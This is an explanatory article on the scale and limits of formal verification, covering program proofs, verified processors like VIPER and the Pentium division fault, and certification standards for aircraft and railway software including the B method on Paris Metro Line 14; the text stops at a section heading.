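# How far formal verification scales: the most complex systems proved correct, and the assumptions behind the proofs

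## What a proof of correctness says about a system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a computer system satisfies a precise statement of what the system should do, in every case the model covers. Engineers use it mostly where a fault would be dangerous or expensive to repair: in processors, operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the software that controls trains and aircraft. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, surveyed 32 verified systems in use and found considerable disagreement about whether the practice can spread beyond a few costly, life-critical projects. A verified system is not necessarily certified, meaning accepted by an authority under a published standard.

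Most software is tested rather than proved correct, by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. *seL4*, which reports the proof of an operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference with a line of code that computes x / y if x is less than y, and y / x otherwise. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, execute every part of that line but miss the division by zero that occurs when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A proof covers every possible input in one argument, whereas testing them all is rarely feasible. Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that even a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs.

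### Model, specification and proof

Every verification result has a model, a specification and a proof. The model describes the system mathematically. It may describe the design alone, the source code under formal rules for the programming language, or the compiled program together with an instruction-set model (a formal description of what each processor instruction does). The specification defines mathematically what the system must do or must never do. The proof shows, in logical steps, that the model satisfies the specification, and in modern work a computer checks those steps.

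Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced what is still the usual notation for such results. P {Q} R means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, the postcondition R holds when Q finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y. The proof depends on the invariant x = r + y × q, a condition that holds at the start and after each pass through the loop. It holds at the start because r = x and q = 0, and each pass preserves it because r decreases by y while y × q increases by y.

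The theorem covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs for ever, but the theorem is still true. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. On larger systems, even specialists need time to understand what a specification means. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP* that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a person-week understanding the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

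Many specifications take the form of a second, simpler system. Refinement is a proof that this abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed system. For example, code that always picks the highest-priority program that is ready to run refines an abstract scheduler that may pick any ready program. The usual technique, forward simulation, defines a relation between the states of the two systems and shows that whenever the detailed system takes a step from a related state, the abstract one can take a step that leaves them related again. Refinement can be proved in stages, from design to source code and further. Any property stated as preconditions and postconditions that holds of the abstract description then holds of the detailed system, though some security properties cannot be stated in that form.

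### Binary search, over the integers and in 32 bits

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, lo and hi, that mark the ends of the range where the key may still be. At each step, it inspects the entry at the midpoint, (lo + hi) / 2 rounded down. If that entry is smaller than the key, lo moves to the position just after it. If it is larger, hi moves to the position just before it. If it equals the key, the program returns its position. If lo passes hi, the program reports that the key is absent. For a list of n entries at positions 0 to n − 1, the specification is that the program returns a position that holds the key, or reports that the key is absent if no position holds it.

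The invariant is that every entry before lo is smaller than the key, every entry after hi is larger, and 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi + 1 ≤ n.

- At the start lo = 0 and hi = n − 1. No entries lie outside the stretch, so the invariant holds.
- On each pass lo ≤ hi, so the midpoint lies between them: lo ≤ mid ≤ hi. If the entry at mid is too small, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and lo can safely move to mid + 1. The argument for hi is the mirror image.
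- If the program leaves the loop without a match, then lo = hi + 1. Every position is now either before lo or after hi, so the key is nowhere in the list.
- The length of the stretch, hi − lo + 1, never falls below zero and shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end.

The argument is short, but the program is easy to get wrong without it. Meyer presents five plausible versions, each of which crashes, runs forever or returns a wrong position, and then one that an automatic prover accepts.

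If lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, the midpoint should be 1.75 billion. But many languages store an integer in 32 bits, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. The sum of lo and hi, 3.5 billion, is too large. In Java it wraps round to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to read an entry at a negative position and stops with an error. In C the consequences are unpredictable.

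Jon Bentley proved and then tested a binary search with this midpoint in his book *Programming Pearls* in the 1980s. Bloch (2006) reported the fault in *Extra, Extra*. He had written the same line into Java's standard library, and it broke someone's program about nine years later. The search fails only on lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. The repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which never leaves the range. Bloch's alternative repair for C was also faulty, because it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard doesn't define the result if that sum overflows. He corrected it in 2008.

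The proof is valid for a machine whose integers have no upper limit, because the step lo ≤ mid ≤ hi is true of the integers. As Meyer notes, Bentley had conceded in 1983 that his proof left "word overflow" open. Hoare had been more explicit that machines handle overflow differently. A machine may fail to complete the operation, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round, and a proof that assumes one of these rules holds only on machines that follow it. In the example, a machine that returned the largest number would compute the midpoint as 1,073,741,823, which is below lo. The program would then move lo back to 1,073,741,824, compute the same midpoint again and never stop.

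### The trusted computing base

A proof's trusted computing base is everything that nobody has proved but that must be right for the proved statement to hold of the real system. In Bentley's proof, it included computer arithmetic. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on proofs about compiled programs, divides its own base into the theorem statement, which has to capture what people meant by "correct"; the model of the processor and operating system; and the proof checker, with the computer it runs on. In this division, Bentley's overflow is a fault in the model. If he had specified the wrong task, the fault would have been in the theorem statement, and checking the proof would not have found it.

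Proving more of a system shrinks its trusted base. *Granite* (2026) extends a proof down to the circuits of a processor, so nobody has to trust the circuit design. The base still includes a description, about 700 lines long, of what the instructions do and what they may leak, a model of the memory and the outside world, and the tool that prints the circuits in a hardware language. If somebody proves a program correct against the description and joins the two proofs, nobody has to trust the description either, because it no longer appears in the combined theorem.

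Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof concerns a formal model and can never by itself establish a fact about a deployed machine. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that alters memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Formal models generally assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer violates this assumption, so it makes the machine insecure even though the proofs remain valid. Murray and van Oorschot still consider a proof worth having, because it lets an evaluator set aside large parts of the code and concentrate on whether the assumptions hold.

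### Kinds of property

Functional correctness means that a system does what its specification requires for every allowed input. The binary-search theorem is an example. Functional correctness is among the strongest properties one can prove, but many projects prove different or weaker ones.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as two trains getting a green signal for the same section of track at once. Signals that stay red for ever satisfy this property. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, so an invariant that excludes the bad state is enough for a proof. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting train getting a green signal. No finite wait violates this property, so the proof needs something else, typically a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, like the length of the range left to search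 in a binary search.

Information-flow properties limit what one party can learn about another's secrets. For example, a password checker should take the same time whichever letter is wrong. A checker that compares letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch always gives the right answer, so it is functionally correct, but an attacker who times it can guess the password letter by letter. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs that cryptographic code computes the right results and never aborts. The programmers wrote that code in a style meant to keep its timing independent of secrets, but the proofs do not cover leakage. An information-flow proof covers only the channels in its model. Murray and van Oorschot discuss one for ARM processors whose model includes registers and memory but no clock, so the proof cannot rule out timing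 leaks.

### Families of method

Model checking explores all the states that a model can reach and reports a failing run if it finds one. It needs little human labour once the model exists. But the number of states multiplies with every component, so users generally check a simplified version of the system. When the tool finds a bug, Meyer notes, they must establish that the bug is in the original system and not a product of the simplification. Simplification can also hide a real bug. For example, a model checker could try binary search on every list of up to eight entries and miss the integer overflow, unless its users had also shrunk the machine's integers.

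Automatic solvers can prove properties of a program after a programmer has annotated the code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. A tool turns the annotated program into formulas, called proof obligations, and a solver such as Z3 tries to prove each one. Writing the annotations is laborious because full verification generally requires an invariant for each loop, and *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) describes finding good ones as a continuing challenge. Solvers may also fail on harder mathematics, and they are large programs that can contain errors. One way to catch these errors is to have the solver record its reasoning and check it with a small verified program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) did this for the standard library of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and confirmed 95.9% of the proof obligations; 87 still depended on Z3 alone, many of them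 in nonlinear arithmetic. Even with such a check, the translation of the problem into the solver's language may still have to be trusted, according to *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for cryptographic proof systems.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximations, such as ranges of values. If lo and hi can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,647, their sum can reach 4,294,967,294, so an analyser that tracks ranges reports a possible overflow in Bentley's line without any annotation. It would also wrongly report one in the repaired line, because the two ranges do not record that lo never exceeds hi. Finer approximations avoid that false alarm but take more computation. The method requires very little work from the programmer, but it usually establishes only general properties such as the absence of crashes.

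In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person constructs the proof and the program checks it. The method can handle any property expressible in the logic, even over infinitely many states, but large systems take many person-years of work. Its results depend on a proof kernel, the small part of the assistant that checks every logical step. The search procedures around the kernel can be complex and unreliable, since the kernel rejects any false step they produce. *seL4* puts the size of a completely independent checker for its proofs at a few hundred lines. A kernel cannot detect a wrong model, however, so it would accept Bentley's proof over unbounded integers.

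### Measures of complexity

Which verified system is the most complex depends on how one measures complexity. Lines of code are a poor measure because systems of similar size can be difficult to verify for different reasons. EiffelBase 2, a library of data structures verified with an automatic solver, has about 8,000 lines, and the seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Meyer attributes the library's difficulty to its pointer manipulations and the many features of its programming language. The kernel is difficult because its parts depend on one another, so every operation that might affect a shared list has to preserve the invariant about that list.

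Lines of proof seem to reflect difficulty better than lines of code do (seL4 took 200,000 lines of proof), but they also depend on how much the tools automate and how tersely people write the proofs. Concurrency can matter more than length. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so a short program that runs on several processors may be harder to prove correct than a long one that runs on a single processor.

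Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk from the seL4 project, places verified systems on two further scales: the strength of the property and the distance between the model and the real machine. There is no natural way to rank a proof that a million lines of code never divide by zero against a proof of everything that ten thousand lines do. On the distance scale, the lowest level that software proofs usually reach is the binary, the compiled machine code, and a proof at that level removes the need to trust the compiler. Cedar, a language for access-control policies, is at the other end. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes proving properties of a readable model and then testing rigorously, but not proving, that the deployed Rust code behaves like the model. A theorem about Cedar's model may be as strong as one about a kernel's machine code, but the model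 is further from the program that runs.

Comparing two verified systems requires at least six facts about each: the size of the code, the size of the proof, the effort the verification took, the property proved, the level the proof reaches, and what is still trusted without proof.

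## Early doubts and verified processors, from 1979

### Proofs that nobody reads, and machines that nobody can prove

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere, not by checking a long chain of formal steps. In their view, this social process is what catches mistakes. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician, Heawood, found the flaw.

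"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that proofs of programs could never be tested as mathematical proofs are, by mathematicians reading and discussing them. The proof of even a small program ran to dozens of dull pages that nobody would read. If an automatic verifier took a 300-line program and returned a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", the programmer would have to take the result on faith. They expected that the word would never appear for a real system. Real specifications were often about as long as the systems they described and changed daily, and a proof of one program might not carry over to another that differed by a single line. They noted that nobody had yet verified a working system.

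A proof kernel answers the complaint about reading, because people then have to read only the theorem and the definitions behind it. The prediction about working systems failed within a few years. *Program Verification*, a 1980s survey by Robert Boyer and J Moore, lists a verified network interface of more than 4,200 lines. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that De Millo and his co-authors had made some excellent observations but had argued against only the most naive advocates of verification.

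Their objection about specifications still stands. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. At that step, verification still depends on people reading and arguing, as Pierce did with the seL4 theorem. Their point about change also remains partly valid. A computer can easily recheck an old proof against a modified program, but if the check fails, somebody has to repair the proof.

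The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can reason about it deductively, but Fetzer argued that a program is a causal model of such a structure, and that only observation can show whether a machine behaves as the model predicts. He concluded that complete assurance about a running program was impossible even in theory. Verification researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, since they had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. That reply leaves his main conclusion intact, but engineers can still bring the model closer to the machine, and in the 1980s several groups tried to extend it down to the circuits of a processor.

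### VIPER

Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the 32-bit VIPER processor for systems in which a fault could kill. They deliberately kept it simple, with no interrupts, and it stopped whenever it detected an error. The designers described it at four levels. The top level was a mathematical function that gave the contents of the registers and memory after one instruction. The "major-state" level split each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block level described units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the lowest level described the gates. Proofs linking all four levels would have shown that the gates carry out instructions as specified.

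The project completed a formal proof only for the link between the top two levels. John Cullyer of RSRE first proved it by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then redid the work with the proof assistant HOL and found that the major-state description was wrong. For instance, it checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. She corrected the description and completed the proof, which took six months and more than a million elementary inferences, and reported it in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*. But as Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, the same expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof never had to evaluate it and would have succeeded even if the expression contained a mistake.

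Cohn next tried to link the top level directly to the block level. She derived what the block model does for every instruction, but the work stopped before she had shown that the results match the specification. For addition, for example, the top level extends both numbers to 33 bits, adds them and cuts the 34-bit sum to 32 bits, while the block level adds the 32-bit numbers and cuts a 33-bit sum. Both keep the lowest 32 bits, so the results are obviously equal, but a formal proof needs lemmas about bit strings that nobody had proved. In other cases the agreement was much less obvious.

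RSRE relied on simulation for the step down to the gates. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test pattern with the second input marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns. Brock and Hunt reviewed VIPER's verification for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). They found that nobody had proved that the patterns covered every case, and that RSRE had checked the arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices. The simulations also used a block description in a different language from Cohn's, with no formal connection between the two. John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, replied in a foreword to the review that a new tool had since confirmed the low-level design of a later version, apart from comparators with too many inputs for it to analyse.

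Even with every link completed, the theorem would have been weak, because the top-level specification omitted resets and memory timeouts, both important to safety, and did not define signed integers. So a programmer could not have used it to prove that VIPER's addition instruction adds two signed numbers. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified, though they thought its designers had specified it more thoroughly than ordinary engineering practice would have allowed.

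VIPER's promoters had meanwhile advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. In January 1988 the Ministry had licensed the technology to a small firm, Charter Technologies. VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian company building railway signalling, threatened legal action in July 1990, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989. It later sued the Ministry but failed as a business before the case was heard, so no court ever ruled on what counts as a proof (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The Ministry told Parliament that the matter was a debate among theoreticians, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that none of its own safety-critical systems used VIPER (Hansard 1991). Three years earlier, it had expected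 to put the chip in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988).

Kershaw conceded Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct. But VIPER's main gaps were missing proofs that one mathematical description of the processor matched the next. Such proofs were possible, and the advertisements implied that they existed.

### The Computational Logic stack

Brock and Hunt judged VIPER partly by comparing it with a processor from their own company, Computational Logic, Inc., of Austin, Texas. Even when a program's source code has been verified, the compiler and the hardware beneath it may still be wrong. *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (Bevier, Hunt and Young, 1987) described this gap, which the company had set out to close.

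Bevier, Hunt and colleagues (1989), in *Special Issue on System Verification*, presented four verified components: a gate-level design for a 32-bit processor, the FM8502; an assembler, linker and loader for the assembly language Piton; a compiler for a small language related to Pascal; and a simple operating-system kernel. The group proved all of them with one theorem prover, Nqthm, so the theorems fitted together without the translations between languages that had weakened VIPER. They proved functional correctness down to the gate-level design, meaning that a program compiled, loaded and run on the modelled gates would behave as the definition of its source language required.

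Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, however, because its design had single gates driving more inputs than real circuits allow. The model of a gate did not include this limit. In 1991 Hunt and Brock designed and verified a successor, the FM9001, in a new hardware language, and had it made. Moore rewrote the part of the assembler that generated machine code and proved it again, which allowed the layers above to move to the new chip. This is a modest counterexample to the claim that a proof cannot survive a change to the system, though the designers had planned the layers with proof in mind. Matt Wilding, who wrote a verified program to play the game Nim, reported that the program, the Piton compiler and the chip all worked the first time, without having undergone conventional testing. The stack showed that proofs at different levels can be joined, but its processor and languages were far simpler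 than those on sale at the time, and verifying a commercial processor was still well out of reach.

### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers incorrectly. The quotient of 4,195,835 and 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374. Intel considered the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million (Ken Shirriff, *Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

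The Pentium computed a quotient in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it looked up the next digit q in a table, using the leading bits of the divisor D and of the current remainder P, and then replaced P with 4(P − qD). Later digits can make up for an imperfect choice, but the current digit and all later ones can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the division must maintain the invariant that the size of P never exceeds 8/3 × D. When P is at this limit, the right digit is 2, and the next remainder is 4(8/3 − 2)D = 8/3 × D, which is still allowed. The faulty table returned 0 instead of 2 at a few places near the limit. The next remainder was then up to four times the limit, and later digits could not correct the result.

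Intel said that an error in a script had dropped five entries from the table. Shirriff examined the circuitry and found 16 missing entries, five of which cause wrong answers. He traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Testing cannot rule out such faults, because there are too many inputs to try. Two 64-bit operands can form 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Random tests might have caught the Pentium fault, since Intel estimated that it affected one random division in nine billion. But engineers at Centaur Technology, another processor company, later found a fault in a floating-point adder that occurred for exactly one pair of numbers in extended precision. They found it while trying to prove the adder correct, and their proof runs in under an hour.

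The $475 million gave chip makers a reason to pay for proofs, since a circuit cannot be patched like software once the chip is sold. They also had an unusually good specification for floating-point arithmetic. MacKenzie describes how one compound-interest problem gave four different answers on four calculators, and how manufacturers and academics negotiated a common standard between 1977 and 1985. For the basic operations, the standard requires the exact mathematical result, correctly rounded, which specifies what a divider must do without mentioning its circuits. VIPER had no comparable specification, even for signed addition.

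### Proving an arithmetic unit correct

Symbolic simulation runs a circuit on variables instead of zeros and ones. For inputs a and b and an incoming carry c, a one-bit adder produces the formulas a ⊕ b ⊕ c for the sum and (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b)) for the outgoing carry, where ⊕ is true if exactly one side is true. One run covers all eight combinations of inputs, and a run of a 64-bit adder can cover all 2^128 pairs. The tool must then show that the formulas equal those in the specification. Many tools store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs that are identical for equal functions if both use the same order of variables. Diagrams for adders stay small if the order is well chosen, but those for multipliers grow exponentially with the number of bits, so engineers have to divide a multiplier into stages and prove each one correct. After the Pentium fault, the computer scientist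 Randal Bryant used such diagrams to check that a division table keeps the remainder within its permitted range. Edelman (1996) was unsure whether the method would apply directly to the Pentium chip.

Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of one circuit, typically the designers' hardware code and the list of gates that a tool produces from it. The checker pairs the registers in the two descriptions and proves that the logic between them computes the same functions. It needs little human help, but it cannot find a mistake that both descriptions share. If Shirriff is right that the Pentium's table was defined incorrectly, gates that correctly implemented that definition would have passed.

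Theorem proving can handle mathematics that automatic methods cannot, such as why a sequence of approximations always ends in a correctly rounded quotient. In 1995 Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used ACL2, the successor to Nqthm, to prove this for the division routine in AMD's K5 processor. The routine was microcode, a small program inside the processor that carries out a complex instruction, and they assumed that the adder and multiplier it used were correct. In practice engineers combine the methods, using a theorem prover to join results that automatic tools have established about the parts.

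### From the execution engine to the instruction set

In 2009 Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported verifying the execution cluster of the Core i7, the component that computes the results of all the processor's microinstructions, the small steps into which it breaks each instruction. They used symbolic simulation to verify the cluster's data paths, control logic and internal state, and Intel trusted the results enough to drop coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. The work took about twenty person-years. It established that the cluster's design was functionally correct, assuming the rest of the processor sent it valid inputs. It did not cover caches or instruction fetching.

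Arm's engineers took a broader but less thorough approach. Reid and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had mechanically translated Arm's reference manual, which defines each instruction in a precise notation, into a hardware description language. A model checker could then search for any sequence of instructions on which a processor's behavior differed from the manual. They applied the method to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to designs that execute instructions out of order, and found bugs in every one that would have been hard to find by simulation. The searches generally covered only a limited number of steps, so finding no bug did not prove that a processor was correct.

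Proofs about compiled programs also need an instruction-set model like Arm's translated manual. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere developed Sail, a language for writing such models, and used it to describe Arm's instruction set and the open instruction set RISC-V. Tools can turn one Sail description into an emulator, which people can test by running real software, and into definitions for several proof assistants. If hardware engineers prove a processor correct against the same model that programmers use to verify their software, they can combine the two proofs, as in the Computational Logic stack.

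For small processors, proofs now cover much of the core. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* announced that lowRISC, a non-profit developer of open chip designs, had formally verified a small processor core with built-in memory protection. The proof is unbounded, meaning it covers executions of any length. lowRISC also adapted it to Ibex, the main processor in the OpenTitan security chip, and continues to test both designs conventionally. *Granite*, the 2026 proof that extends to a processor's circuits, still assumes that its model of the memory is correct.

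No manufacturer appears to have published anything comparable for a whole laptop or server processor. Published work on those processors includes proofs of arithmetic units and selected blocks, and systematic searches for bugs in the pipeline. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords called microcode one of the most complex parts of a processor and found little published work on proving it correct. Companies may have proved more than they disclose, so outsiders cannot tell what share of a current high-end chip has a proof.

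All these proofs apply only to a design file. Equivalence checking can show that the gates match the hardware code, but errors can still enter during layout and manufacture, and a correct chip can still wear out. To guard against faulty design tools and manufacture, Kershaw's group sponsored a second, independent gate-level design of VIPER in a different technology.

The models need checking as well. When Cohn turned VIPER's block diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the mistake and discovered it only later, by chance inspection. Researchers have since found errors in the Sail model of RISC-V too. A proved block also depends on its unproved neighbours, since a correct divider will still produce a wrong result if the memory system supplies the wrong number. And a processor can match its instruction-set model but still leak secrets through speculative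 execution, in which it does work in advance based on a guess about what the program will need.

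## Railways, aircraft and certification standards, from the 1980s

A theorem is about a model, but a certification authority has to decide whether people may use a particular product. It certifies the product if an assessor finds that the developers have supplied the evidence a published standard requires. That evidence can include proofs, but also includes plans, reviews, test reports and records of who checked whose work. A certificate covers a named version and may expire.

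According to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard for railway software, nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety program of any real complexity is free of faults, particularly mistakes in its specification or design. The standard still highly recommends formal proof for the most critical programs, along with many other safeguards.

### Security products: the Common Criteria

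The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer writes a security target, which describes what the product protects and under what assumptions, and a laboratory examines the evidence for its claims. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels. A higher level requires more evidence, but the claims themselves may be modest.

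| Level | Official description | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests; a search for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's own tests; a basic design; a vulnerability analysis |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The code of all the security functions; a more detailed design |
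| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation, which has fixed rules but no full mathematical basis |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies; a simple, layered design |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal descriptions and proofs about the design |

EAL4 is the highest level that a developer is likely to reach economically with an existing product. EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". The proofs at EAL7 do not replace testing. The laboratory must test more thoroughly than at EAL6 and must still look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit. Like EAL6, EAL7 requires a complete mapping between the design and the code, but this mapping need not be a proof. The seL4 proofs, which extend to the kernel's C code,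 therefore go further than EAL7 requires.

Common Criteria (2025) lists corrections to the 2022 edition. The newest text is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). ISO published the part on assurance levels in April 2026 and the part on individual evidence requirements a month later.

### Aircraft software: DO-178C and DO-333

Aviation authorities assess software under DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in late 2011. Developers must trace each requirement for the aircraft system through high-level and low-level software requirements to the source code and the executable program, and verify every step. Under the previous edition, DO-178B of 1992, a company that wanted credit for a proof had to make its own case to the authority. Users complained that they had no objective criteria for judging such a project, according to *Proposed Formal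 Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, supplied those criteria and remains the current edition.

DO-333 allows a proof to replace tests that check code against its requirements. A tester also has to measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests executed. A proof executes nothing, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain:

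- Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
- They must show that no output depends on an input that the design does not connect to it.
- They must look for code that serves no requirement. This takes a manual review, because no practical tool can find all unreachable code.

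Airbus used this approach for parts of the software in the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each C function as preconditions and postconditions, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets them. Airbus began before DO-333 existed, so it had to get the authorities to accept the method as an alternative to unit testing. The high-level requirements remained informal, so Airbus still tested how the parts work together, along with timing and hardware behaviour. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus certification expert, report that the proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, largely because a computer can repeat the proofs after each change.

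At Dassault, another aircraft maker, engineers applied proof to flight-control programs of about 50,000 lines each, to check whether abnormal inputs could violate any of a few hundred assertions, mostly about ranges. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and automatic provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, as much as one round of the manual analysis it replaced, so it saved work from the second release onward.

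A proof about source code also needs evidence that the compiler preserved the proved property. Airbus gets this evidence by examining the compiled code. *Military Embedded Systems* describes another check for SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof, in which engineers run the integration tests with and without the preconditions and postconditions compiled into the program and compare the outputs. Another approach is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, which is now used in some certified products. NASA commissioned the study that led to *DO-333 Case Studies* in 2012 because it expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 itself provides.

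### Railway software: EN 50128 and EN 50716

In November 2023 CENELEC replaced EN 50128, long the European standard for railway software, with EN 50716. National bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. EN 50716 grades software by the risk its failure would pose, from Basic Integrity through safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. It recommends formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 3 and 4, so a developer who omits it at those levels must give reasons.

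At the two highest levels, CENELEC approves two combinations of methods for checking a software component. One consists of formal proof, testing and a measure of test coverage. The other replaces the proof with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Testing is mandatory in both, so a railway engineer can use a proof instead of static analysis but cannot drop component tests as Airbus did. The standard also recommends against artificial intelligence and machine learning at SIL 1 to 4, though a developer may use them with a written justification.

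### The B method and Paris Metro Line 14

The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, is a way of proving software correct while writing it.

1. The engineer turns the written requirements into an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant and operations. Here the variables are two sets of track sections: *occupied*, and *green* for those whose entry signal is green. The invariant is that no section belongs to both. When a train enters section s, an operation adds s to *occupied* and removes it from *green*.
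2. A tool generates proof obligations for the machine. For this operation, the formula is that if *occupied* ∩ *green* = ∅, then (*occupied* ∪ {s}) ∩ (*green* − {s}) = ∅. It holds because s is no longer green and no other section has changed. If the engineer had forgotten to remove s from *green*, the proof would have failed before anyone wrote code.
3. The engineer refines the machine by replacing each set with a list of true-or-false entries, one for each section. A linking invariant states that an entry is true exactly when its section belongs to the set. The new operation sets one entry to true and another to false, and further obligations require the lists to match the sets afterwards.
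4. After enough refinements, the model contains only assignments, conditions and loops that an ordinary programming language also has. A translator then turns it into Ada or C.

Atelier B (2021), a presentation about the main tool for the B method, traces the method's industrial use to a failure on Line D of the Lyon metro, begun in 1979, where engineers struggled with the budget and schedule of the automatic pilot until 1992. RATP, the Paris transport operator, then chose B for Line 14, the city's first driverless metro, which opened in 1998. Matra Transport wrote more than 110,000 lines of B and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reports 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved 91.9% of them automatically, and people proved the other 2,250 or so with its help in 7.1 person-months,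 not counting the work of writing the models.

The tool's makers report that nobody found a bug in this software after the proofs, in testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY sells the tool, so its account isn't independent, but the line has run for more than 25 years.

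The proofs covered only the safety-critical functions, and they depended on facts outside the software. They could show that the program responded correctly to a track sensor's reading, but not that the sensor had detected a train. Proofs of this kind also don't limit how long anything takes. In the signalling example, a section becomes occupied and loses its green signal in a single step, whereas a real lamp takes time to change. The layout of the line reached the software as data. Siemens (2007) lists pre-computed tables and fixed configuration data among the features of Line 14, and every proof about the program would still hold if a distance in such a table were wrong. EN 50716 now treats this data separately. It makes functional testing of the data mandatory and, at SIL 3 and 4, highly recommends proving it correct.

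The proofs also did not cover the translator or the Ada compiler. As a safeguard, Matra combined B with a "vital coded processor", a technique that attaches check codes to values so that errors during execution show up as invalid codes.

Later projects were larger. Siemens described the control software for New York's Canarsie line as more complex, partly because it had to compute speed and energy continuously instead of looking them up. For the shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007, CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports that one of two programs had 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada and 62,056 proofs. The mailing-list message gives only 158,000 lines for the whole project, so the size is uncertain, but both counts are well above Line 14's.

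### Astrée and Airbus flight control

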